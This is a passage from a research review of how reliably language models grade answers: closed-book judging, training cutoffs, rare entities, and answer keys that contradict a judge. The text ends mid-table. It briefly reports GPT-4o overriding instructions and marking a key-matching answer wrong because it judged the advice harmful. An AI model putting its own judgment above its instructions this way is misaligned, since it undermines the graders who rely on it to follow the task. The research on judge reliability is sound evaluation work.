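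The Qwen models scored 0.07 and 0.20 without an answer key or passages. Both gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, although it was the worst of the six, with 4.2% of its answers correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, so their estimates of its accuracy must have been at least 65% and 87%, respectively.

The study does not isolate the cause, but one likely reason is that Qwen3-14B had written the answers it judged. It would probably rate a figure it had made up from memory as plausible, and a smaller model from the same family might do the same. The systems that searched the literature could report figures that neither judge would have predicted.

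Of the 755 questions, 384 concern papers from 2022 to 2026, and the rest concern earlier work. Han and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy separately for the two periods, so it is unclear whether recent findings were harder to grade. The questions also follow templates and cover a single field. Another weakness is that six of the computed answers in the key relied on unusually high efficiencies, many of which came from cells measured under indoor light. Leaving those questions out changed none of the rankings and barely affected the kappas.

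### Do judges err toward generosity?

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference answer appeared in the prompt. In three languages, the judges tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and comparison with human labels showed that the reversals were generally right. The 85% is a maximum and doesn't indicate how often verdicts typically changed.

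The Qwen judges in the solar-cell study fit this description, since each accepted about half or more of the wrong answers. Opus fits it less well, because it rejected nearly a third of the right answers. As the theory suggests, a judge that lacks a fact can be too lenient or too strict. Stronger models may be more likely to reject claims they can't confirm, but three judges from two developers are too few to establish that.

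### When a key does not settle the answer

An answer key can make even a weak judge useful if the question has one right answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct, to test 14 "decision models", which are designed to give quick verdicts. With a key, 11 of the 14 were right 90 to 93% of the time, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Claude Opus.

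The key reduced accuracy when many different answers were acceptable. On a test of following precise instructions, one of these models, Kev-4B, was right 28% of the time with a key and 50% with a checklist of requirements. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found a similar problem with summaries, where a model summary led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors.

Legal writing also allows many acceptable answers. A small Polish experiment suggests that an AI grader can be far too generous even when it has the correct legal analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a ruling on a case. The official examiners marked the rulings, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

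| Ruling written by | Examiners' mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish open model) | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The examiners and GPT-4o disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, for which the examiners gave all three rulings zero out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. Some of the rulings cited articles that do not exist. The marks for language were much closer, and the examiners found the texts convincing at first glance. GPT-4o had been given the correct analysis, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its marks well. It apparently failed to apply the analysis to a fluent text. The experiment covered only three rulings and one AI grader from 2024, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

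Expert marks in law are also less certain than a median computed from a database. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5 or 6. The strictest examiner gave it 1 point because it did not cite the decisive section of the law, although it reached an acceptable conclusion. A judge that disagreed with that examiner would have agreed fairly well with the other two.

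### What models know about rare entities

Most research on rare entities tests whether models can answer questions about them. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced an influential early example, PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions about simple facts, such as who directed a film. PopQA uses monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject is.

On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, an open model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 answered 19%. Size mainly helped with popular subjects. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

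PopQA also shows that a correct answer doesn't always mean the model has learned the fact. Models did fairly well at naming the country of even obscure subjects, because a subject's name often hints at its country. When a question had few possible answers, they also tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a color. Questions about authors and directors offered fewer clues, and the larger models' accuracy on them depended strongly on the subject's popularity. A closed-book judge's accuracy on rare entities would probably also depend on how easy the facts were to guess.

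The effect of an entity's popularity varies among newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout could state about 600 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It sorted the entities by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. Llama 4 Scout produced only 6 to 8% of the recorded facts, and 51 to 54% of what it stated was correct, with no clear difference between well-known and obscure entities. An AI judge may therefore be unreliable on well-known entities as well as obscure ones.

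### Correct names that look like errors

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to judging in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Earlier researchers had checked each fact in them for a benchmark called FActScore, and Yeh and colleagues used these checks to label every short piece of text as correct or false. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date was correct and the place was false.

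The researchers then ran the biographies through seventeen other models and used five methods to calculate how uncertain each model was about each piece of text. They expected a model to be more uncertain about a false name or date than about a correct one. With Llama 3 8B, the simplest method, which uses the probability the model assigns to each word, scored 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The best method scored 0.78. At its best setting, it found 66% of the false pieces, but 62% of the pieces it flagged were true.

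Many of these false alarms were names. The best method gave high uncertainty to "American" and to the film title "A Bronx Tale", although both were accurate. A specific name is hard to predict even when it is right, because many other names could have appeared in its place. Larger models were seldom much better at this than smaller ones.

A judge that relied on the same measure of surprise would tend to reject correct but unfamiliar details. But Yeh and colleagues measured word probabilities rather than asking the models for verdicts. They also did not separate famous people from obscure ones, so the study can't show whether the false alarms were more common for rare entities.

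### Missing facts and faulty reasoning

Few studies seem to have directly tested how closed-book judging varies with the popularity of the subject. The nearest is *CoLoTa*, by Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025), a set of 3,300 items, half of them questions and half claims that a model must label true or false. The researchers took items from two older benchmarks and replaced the famous people and things in them with obscure ones. For example, an item about whether François Mitterrand and Barack Obama could have met as presidents became one about whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met as council members.

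In both cases the model has to compare two periods in office, so the reasoning is much the same, but it is less likely to know the dates for obscure people. OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and other models of the time had much more trouble with the obscure versions, and often made up facts about the people instead of declining to answer. The results measure accuracy on true-or-false claims, but not how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects another model's answers at each level of popularity.

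Toroghi and colleagues also found more reasoning errors on the obscure items, which is harder to explain by missing knowledge alone. One example is the question of whether most people in New York would be wearing jackets on the birthday of Rajyavardhan Rathore, an Indian politician and former sports shooter. A model can fail because it doesn't know the birthday, or because it knows the date but draws the wrong conclusion about the weather. Each item in CoLoTa comes with the facts and the inference rule needed to solve it, so a researcher can tell these failures apart by supplying the facts and seeing whether the error remains.

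Giving the judges the right answers removed most of GPT-4o's errors in grading finance answers and nearly all of Opus's errors on solar-cell questions. But an answer key supplies both the facts and the result of the reasoning, so these improvements don't show which one the judge lacked. On many of the solar-cell questions, Opus clearly lacked the facts, because it couldn't have worked out the median of measurements it hadn't seen. The finance questions often required a calculation as well, so GPT-4o may have known the accounting rule but applied it wrongly.

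Supplying documents can fill in a missing fact. In the PopQA experiments, a small model with a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph outperformed GPT-3 on the least popular questions. Documents help less when the judge misreads or misapplies what it already has, as GPT-4o apparently did with the Polish rulings. In that case, a stronger judge, or one that reasons for longer, is more likely to improve the verdict.

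## Experiments with claims about events after the cutoff

Two studies from 2025 tested GPT-4o on claims from before and after its training cutoff, and their results seem to conflict. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its score fell from 70.07% on older claims to 48.74% on newer ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) reports that its accuracy rose from 72.57% to 80.45%. The rise is more surprising, because a judge should do worse on events it never learned about.

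In both studies, the model had no documents or search and could answer true or false or decline to give a verdict. Yang and colleagues used RealFactBench, which has about 6,000 claims from fact-checking websites and older test sets, and compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025. Leaving out 2024 keeps the two groups well apart, which helps because a model's knowledge often fades gradually before its stated cutoff. Saju and colleagues used 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dated 2007 to 2024, and split them at October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff.

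### How the same verdicts can score 80% and 49%

The two studies used different measures. Saju and colleagues report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the fact-checkers' ratings, excluding claims on which the model gave no verdict. Yang and colleagues call their figures accuracy in the text, but their results table labels them macro-F1. For each label, an F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label and what share of the claims with that label it finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "true" and "false", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

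In this invented example, a judge rejects nearly everything on a test where most claims are false.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 15 true claims | 1 | 14 |
| 85 false claims | 6 | 79 |

The judge is right on 80 of the 100 claims. Its F1 score is 0.89 for "false" and 0.09 for "true", so its macro-F1 is 0.49. These are almost exactly GPT-4o's two scores on newer claims. The studies may therefore agree more than they seem to, but neither reports the counts needed to confirm this.

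Yang and colleagues also report the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.405 on the older claims to −0.022 on the 2025 claims. A larger share of false claims can shrink this correlation, but it can't reduce it to zero if the judge still tells true claims from false ones, so GPT-4o apparently could not tell them apart on the 2025 claims.

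The size of the fall is less certain, because the two groups may contain different kinds of claims. RealFactBench covers general knowledge, rumors and news events. GPT-4o's correlations on these were 0.190, 0.167 and −0.001, but its correlation on all the claims together was 0.292. The combined figure can be higher than all three when one kind of claim is true more often and the judge also accepts that kind more often. If the older group contained more general knowledge, part of GPT-4o's 0.405 correlation on that group would come from distinguishing general knowledge from rumors. Yang and colleagues don't report the mix of claims for each period.

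GPT-4o also answered "unknown" more often on the newer claims (29%) than on the older ones (7.5%). The paper doesn't explain whether these answers count as errors in the F1 score, which could affect the comparison.

### Why accuracy might rise after the cutoff

Fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect are false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 214,646 claims from ClaimReview, a shared format in which fact-checking organizations publish their ratings. Of these, 76.3% were false, 19.4% were mixed or unclear and 4.3% were true.

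Saju and colleagues took their newer claims from a feed in the same format and counted "partly false" and "misleading" as false. A judge that rejected every claim in Guo and colleagues' collection would be right 76.3% of the time, or nearly 96% if the mixed ratings also counted as false. GPT-4o's score of 80.45% on newer claims could therefore be no better than the score from rejecting every claim.

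A change in the share of false claims could also explain the rise. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones. It would be right 72.5% of the time if 65% of the claims were false, and 80% of the time if 80% were false. The same judge would therefore improve by about as much as Saju and colleagues found. Most of their older claims came from an earlier dataset, X-Fact, which may have had a different share of false claims, but the paper doesn't give the shares of true and false claims before and after the cutoff.

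Label balance may not be the whole explanation. In a regression that controlled for language, claim type and the fact-checkers' rating, GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict rose by about 10% with each later year of the claim's date. Wording could matter too, since GPT-4o was right on 78.8% of claims phrased as opinions and 64.8% of those phrased as facts. A shift toward opinions would therefore raise its accuracy. Saju and colleagues suggest that models may judge by cues such as plausibility and formality instead of knowledge.

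They also suggest that OpenAI may have updated its models with information from after the official cutoff. But the version of GPT-4o they list dates from May 2024, and the model did just as well in a follow-up test on claims from August 2024 to February 2025. Unless the follow-up used a later version, such updates can't explain that result.

In the follow-up, GPT-4o identified 1,970 of the newer claims as being about specific events after October 2023, but gave a verdict on only 917 of them. Its accuracy was 83.5%, which excludes the claims it did not answer. It judged about 766 claims correctly, or 39% of the 1,970. On claims that did not depend on recent events, its accuracy was 81.7%. Restricting the test to recent events therefore did not produce the expected drop in accuracy, but GPT-4o had chosen both which claims counted as recent events and which ones to answer.

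### New claims about old facts

A claim published after the cutoff may concern something the model learned long before. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how often this happens, using 901 English claims that fact-checkers reviewed in the last three months of 2025. Their examples include:

- Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 that requires emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status.
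- An English town canceled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022.
- British residents over 60 can get a free lifetime exemption from the television licence, which contradicts rules in force since 2020.
- Barron Trump announced a run for the Senate in 2028.

The last claim was new, but a model could reject it by combining two old facts. Senators must be at least 30, and Barron Trump was born in 2006.

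To find such claims, He and colleagues asked each of six models to write a fact-checking article from memory. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract the evidence from that article and the professional one, matched the two sets of evidence item by item, and measured their similarity in three ways. A claim counted as potentially checkable from older knowledge if it passed the threshold on all three measures.

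Between 17.1% and 29.3% of the claims passed, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest rate, but its cutoff is unknown, so its training data may have included some of the news. The four models with known cutoffs ranged from 17.1% to 23.0%. These are rough estimates, since the two meaning-based measures matched human judgments on 76% and 82% of a sample. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee that the model got the decisive fact right.

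When He and colleagues gave all six models web search, the models' accuracy was 5 to 11 points higher on flagged claims than on unflagged ones, although the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash had the best macro-F1 on the flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 had the best on the rest.

This kind of leakage can hide a fall in accuracy after the cutoff, but it is a poor explanation for a rise, because at most it makes the newer claims as easy as the older ones. Its effect also seems too small. GPT-4o-mini was 9.6 points more accurate on the 23% of claims that were flagged, which raised its overall accuracy by only about 2 points. Saju and colleagues found a rise of nearly 8 points for GPT-4o, so label balance, wording or the choice of which claims to answer are more likely causes.

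Removing the leaked claims leaves the labels unbalanced. He and colleagues retested the models on the 154 claims that no measure had flagged for any model. Fact-checkers had refuted 68.2% of these and supported 12.3%, and the rest lacked enough evidence. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 63.6%, less than the 68.2% a judge would get by labeling every claim "refuted". The models scored 39 to 56% on macro-F1, well above the 27% that judge would get.

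### Checking what the judge doesn't know

Guo and colleagues tested what the judge model knew about recent topics instead of relying on dates. They started with 20 topics in the news after October 2023, the training cutoff of their judge, GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model when each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it and what facts it could recall. Judging by its answers, only eight of the 20 were new to the model, including the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and the Paris Olympics. The other 12 were mostly recurring subjects, such as climate change, COVID-19 and 5G, that the model already knew a good deal about.

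In a second stage, the model judged 800 false claims that GPT-4o had written about the eight events, and it named the basis for each verdict.

| Basis the judge gave | False claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Recall of a specific fact | 1 |

Even for events that had passed the first stage, the model had some basis for judging about half of the false claims. For example, a judge can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips without knowing what happened at its 2024 meeting. The model had no basis for judging 17% of the claims about that event, compared with 55 to 63% for the bridge collapse, the Olympics and two other events.

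The check relies on the model's reports about its own knowledge, which can be badly wrong. Guo and colleagues also used it to label only the false claims. Their 40 true claims include several older facts, such as that the Heritage Foundation set up Project 2025, a plan for a conservative American government, in 2022. These facts could have been in the judge's training data, which would make the true claims easier to recognize than intended.

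### Does a briefing help the judge?

The main experiment used the 40 true claims and 240 of the false ones. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, answering as 50 simulated American adults. It gave no true-or-false verdicts, so the results are average ratings and can't be converted into accuracy.

Guo and colleagues compared the ratings with no briefing and with several kinds of briefing. One explained 13 common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. The full briefing combined this explanation with a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. They also tested the reminder alone and a request to consider whether the claim was accurate. They then repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

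The table covers only the false claims for which each model said it had no basis. In the last column, guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge and briefing | True claims | False claims | Chance of ranking the true claim higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 4.03 | 3.75 | 0.601 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy request | 3.89 | 3.65 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reminder only | 4.19 | 3.78 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4o-mini, strategies only | 4.20 | 2.90 | 0.767 |
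| GPT-4o-mini, full | 4.69 | 3.03 | 0.777 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy request | 5.11 | 3.95 | 0.701 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strategies only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full | 5.40 | 3.44 | 0.812 |

Without a briefing, GPT-4o-mini could barely tell true claims from false ones. The full briefing raised its ratings of true claims and lowered its ratings of false ones, so it did more than make the model stricter or more lenient. Telling Gemini about the strategies without the reminder made its ratings worse, lowering them for true claims and leaving them unchanged for false ones.

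A briefing would probably help an ordinary judge less than this improvement suggests. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims with information about persuasion strategies in its prompt, and the briefing then taught the judge to look for those strategies. The true claims came from people working with news reports and official sources. They were about as long as the false ones but often consisted of plain dates and figures. A briefed judge could therefore separate the two groups by style, which would help less with a false claim that only gives the wrong date. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result applies to AI-written misinformation and may not extend to falsehoods written by people.

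### Judging news before the evidence arrives

A judge may also be right to give no firm verdict on recent news if the evidence does not yet exist. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this situation, using 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the claims and people then checked them. The claims divide almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous.

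Each model judged every claim with evidence from three periods: up to three days before the event, up to the day itself, and up to three days after. The evidence consisted of webpage titles, sources and dates. Xu and colleagues scored the answers against the final truth and, separately, against what the evidence available at the time could support. Under the second method, "ambiguous" is the correct answer for any claim, real or fake, that nobody could yet have checked.

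The table gives accuracy for five of the 18 models. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

| Model | Three days before, final truth | Three days before, available evidence | Three days after, final truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8% | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 78.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 23.7% | 69.8% |
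| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5% | 84.2% | 33.5% |

The assessment of some models depends heavily on the scoring method. Before the event, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same against what turned out to be true. When Xu and colleagues gave credit for recognizing missing evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 81% and Llama 24%, because Llama kept giving firm verdicts without evidence to support them.

A high score against the final truth can be a sign that a judge is guessing. Three days before the event, the evidence settled only 694 of the real and fake claims. A judge that followed the evidence perfectly would have called the rest ambiguous and scored about 49%. gpt-oss-120b scored 56%, so it must have guessed correctly on some claims that the evidence could not settle. Xu and colleagues describe such early results as a stress test for hallucination, since guesses based on memory or plausibility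 can raise the score.

Crediting "ambiguous" raises the problem of label balance again. It was the correct answer for 84% of the claims three days before the event, so a judge that always gave it would have been more accurate than every model tested. Macro-F1 helps here too, because that judge would score 30%, while GPT-5.2 scored 64%. Llama 3.1 8B was right on only half of the claims even with the later evidence, so its apparent caution in the early test may have been a tendency to label claims ambiguous regardless of the evidence.

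News from November 2025 came after GPT-5.2's August 2025 cutoff, but as He and colleagues found, a later date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new to the model. As a further check, Xu and colleagues replace real names in the claim, the evidence and the background text with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump". If the verdict changes, the model may have been relying on what it had learned about the name instead of the evidence.

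### False rejection of genuine news

A judge can also reject genuine news from well within its training period. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,421 entertainment articles and 379 hard-news articles on subjects such as politics and crime, all of them genuine. Each model had to label each article real or fake from its text alone.

GPT-5.2 rejected 20.9% of the entertainment articles and 12.1% of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected very few of either kind. The articles come from a dataset published in 2020, before the models' cutoffs, so the results don't measure how these models treat recent news. Still, some judges rejected a substantial share of genuine reports even though the cutoff was not the problem. If researchers found a 20% false-rejection rate on new events, they could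 not attribute it to the cutoff without knowing the rate on comparable older ones.

Although DeepSeek rejected so much genuine news, it caught only 51.3% of the fakes in a separate sample of 347 fake entertainment articles. If nine in ten entertainment articles were genuine, about three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

To test whether the writing style caused the false rejections, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 genuine entertainment articles as hard news. GPT-5.2 then rejected 32% of them, up from 22%, while DeepSeek still rejected 10%. In a sample of 85 false rejections, the most common reason was that the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Another was that it treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable. Both could also lead to false rejections of breaking news, which often starts with a single outlet. The celebrity site TMZ, for instance,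 reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

When Lai told DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news, it corrected 77 of 155 false rejections, with no detectable loss in its ability to catch fakes. The same prompt hardly helped GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran the original prompt, DeepSeek accepted 94 of the 249 genuine articles it had first rejected. A single run can therefore be misleading about individual verdicts, and without a repeat run for comparison, such reversals could be mistaken for the effect of a new prompt.

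### What a sound test needs

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the cutoff on both kinds of error. A better test would start with pairs of claims about the same event, one true and one false, with the same length, style and level of detail. For example, the true claim might give the correct date of a bridge collapse, and the false one a date one week later. The same person or model should write both, so that style doesn't reveal the answer. Pairing the claims would also balance the labels, since half the claims would be true and half false.

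The researchers would then need to check that the judge doesn't know the facts. Before showing it either claim, they could ask it an open question about each fact several times and drop the pairs for which it knows the answer. Asking the model whether it knows a fact isn't enough, because GPT-5 was often right about financial figures it said it didn't know. They should also check whether the judge can rule out the false claim from general knowledge. The judge's error rate on similar pairs about events before the cutoff would serve as a baseline.

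For each period, the report should give the share of true claims rejected, the share of false claims accepted, and how often the judge abstained on each type of claim. A single accuracy figure can hide large changes in these rates. Suppose a judge's false rejections rise from 10% to 40% after the cutoff while its false acceptances fall from 30% to 10%. On a balanced test, its accuracy drops only from 80% to 75%, although it now rejects four times as many true claims. There is some evidence that errors shift in this direction. An earlier study by Fontana and co-authors, cited by He and colleagues, found that performance declined after the cutoff only for true claims.

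## Experiments in which the answer key contradicts the judge

An answer key should supply facts that a judge never learned, and in the finance and solar-cell experiments a correct key removed most of the judges' errors. But a judge may overrule a key that contradicts what it learned in training. The key may also be out of date or list only some of the acceptable answers, and a judge that follows it will then reject correct answers.

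### Swapping the right key for a wrong one

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges answer keys that contradicted the judges' own knowledge. They used about 3,450 questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (which includes many questions whose answers change over time).

For each question, the researchers replaced the answer in the key with a wrong one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which the researchers kept only if all 13 judges identified it as wrong. GPT-4o then wrote two one-sentence answers to each question, one with the original answer and one with the replacement.

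Pairing each of the two keys with each of the two answers gives four combinations. For example, one question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original key is the tiger Shere Khan, and the random swap replaces it with Bing Russell, an American actor. The judge must decide whether the answer agrees with the key, so the required verdict depends on the key, not the book. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave the required verdict in each combination with random swaps on SciQ.

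| Key | Answer being graded | Required verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | 14.0% | 98.8% |

Overall, the swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and GPT-5's from 97.6% to 95.3%. (The 98.5% comes from the paper's main results and is slightly higher than the average of the first two rows.)

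GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing, because it rejected nearly everything. With the swapped key, it rejected 86% of the answers that matched the key and 85.5% of the true answers, which did not match it. In effect, GPT-4o required an answer to agree with both the key and its own knowledge, which was impossible when the key was false. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking made the opposite error, accepting 93% of the answers that matched the swapped key but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted it.

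The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the judges lost when the key changed.

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
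| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges often ignore the key and that larger models are no more reliable. Size alone did not help, but the conclusion seems too broad, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The reasoning version of the larger Qwen model also lost much less than its non-reasoning version. However, reasoning did not always prevent large losses, as Qwen3-4B-Thinking still lost 40 points on SciQ with random swaps.

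The plausible swaps also better indicate how judges treat recent facts, because the correct answer after a change of governor is usually another politician, whereas a random swap can replace a tiger with an actor.

### Which keys judges resist

Judges followed the answer key less reliably when it named a famous person. Lee and colleagues took questions whose answer was a person and replaced that person in the key with one of the 50 most popular or 50 least popular people in PopQA. Dwayne Johnson, for instance, replaced John Hurt as the star of *The Elephant Man*, and the little-known Jeong Ji-u replaced Karpal Singh as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. Every judge lost more accuracy with the famous names. A model's training data probably includes enough about Dwayne Johnson for the model to rule him out, but not enough about Jeong Ji-u.

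This experiment varied the fame of the person in the answer key, not of the question's subject, so it doesn't directly show that judges follow keys better on questions about obscure subjects.

FreshQA labels its questions by how quickly the answer changes. Judges lost the least accuracy on fast-changing facts and tended to lose more on stable ones, perhaps because they had learned the fast-changing facts less firmly.

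Both results are fairly encouraging for facts a judge never learned. A judge would probably follow a key that names Jelavić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva. The risk seems greater when a new fact puts a famous person in an unexpected role. Training data that ends in 2022 would describe Mark Carney as a central banker, so a judge trained on it might not follow a key that names him as Canada's prime minister in 2025.

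Another experiment comes closer to normal grading, where the key is right and the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues selected questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original key, then used the judge's answer as the swapped key. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for separation of church and state, while the original key had "separationism". The judges were about equally accurate with either key.

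The paper takes this as evidence that judges grade well when the key matches their beliefs. But the judges also followed the key about as well when it contradicted their own answer as when it repeated it. GPT-4o did much the same with the experts' keys in the finance experiments. So judges may overrule keys they can recognize as false much more often than keys that correct their mistakes. But some of the judges' own answers may have been weak guesses, so the result is weaker evidence about outdated facts that a judge learned well, such as the name of a long-serving governor.

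### Telling the judge to follow the key

Lee and colleagues used a widely adopted grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA. They also tried four changes to it with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost after the swap with each version of the prompt.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
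| Instruction to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction removed about a third of the loss on random swaps but had little effect on plausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps on all four datasets but made the problem worse for random swaps on every dataset except PopQA.

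To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases with random swaps in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the key. In the *Jungle Book* example, it correctly wrote that the real enemy was Shere Khan and that the key and the answer both gave the wrong name. It then marked the answer incorrect, although the task was to compare the answer with the key and the two matched.

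### Does GPT-5.2 have the same problem?

The small losses for GPT-5 suggest that newer models mostly follow the key, but a later revision of *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) seems to find the opposite. It reports large effects in GPT-5.2 when a text contradicts what the model learned, and suggests that this problem may be worse in stronger judges.

Most of the paper, however, tests how models answer questions. Sun and colleagues started with questions that have at least two defensible answers and found which one each model consistently endorsed. They then gave the model four options and a passage that supported or contradicted that answer. One question was what most people in the Indian village of Kodimunai do for a living. In one passage, many of them fish, and in another, many work in fields such as IT and medicine.

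When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its belief than with one that supported it. This resembles a judge that relies on its own belief instead of the answer key. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradicting one, and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. Here it made the opposite error, following the passage when it should have relied on its own knowledge.

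The two papers therefore measure different things. A judge can match the answer "Bing Russell" to the key "Bing Russell" without knowing anything about the subject. The most similar task in *Task Matters* is copying from a passage the sentence that answers a question, and contradictions had little effect on that task. GPT-5 could be a steady judge of short answers even if GPT-5.2 has trouble answering from a passage that contradicts its knowledge.

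Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o's judging on only 50 examples. Its average kappa with the human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one example, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the answer key was "Yes". The graded answer was also yes, but it repeated advice from an absurd passage, such as sanding down the decayed tooth and applying motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful, although its instructions were to accept the key and not check facts. This is a failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5.2.

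### Keys that have gone out of date

A judge is right to overrule the answer key when the key is wrong. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. India has since overtaken it, so a judge that follows this key will mark "India" wrong.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such keys in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers, and compared these with the keys. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

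| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Share of those with an outdated key | Outdated keys in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
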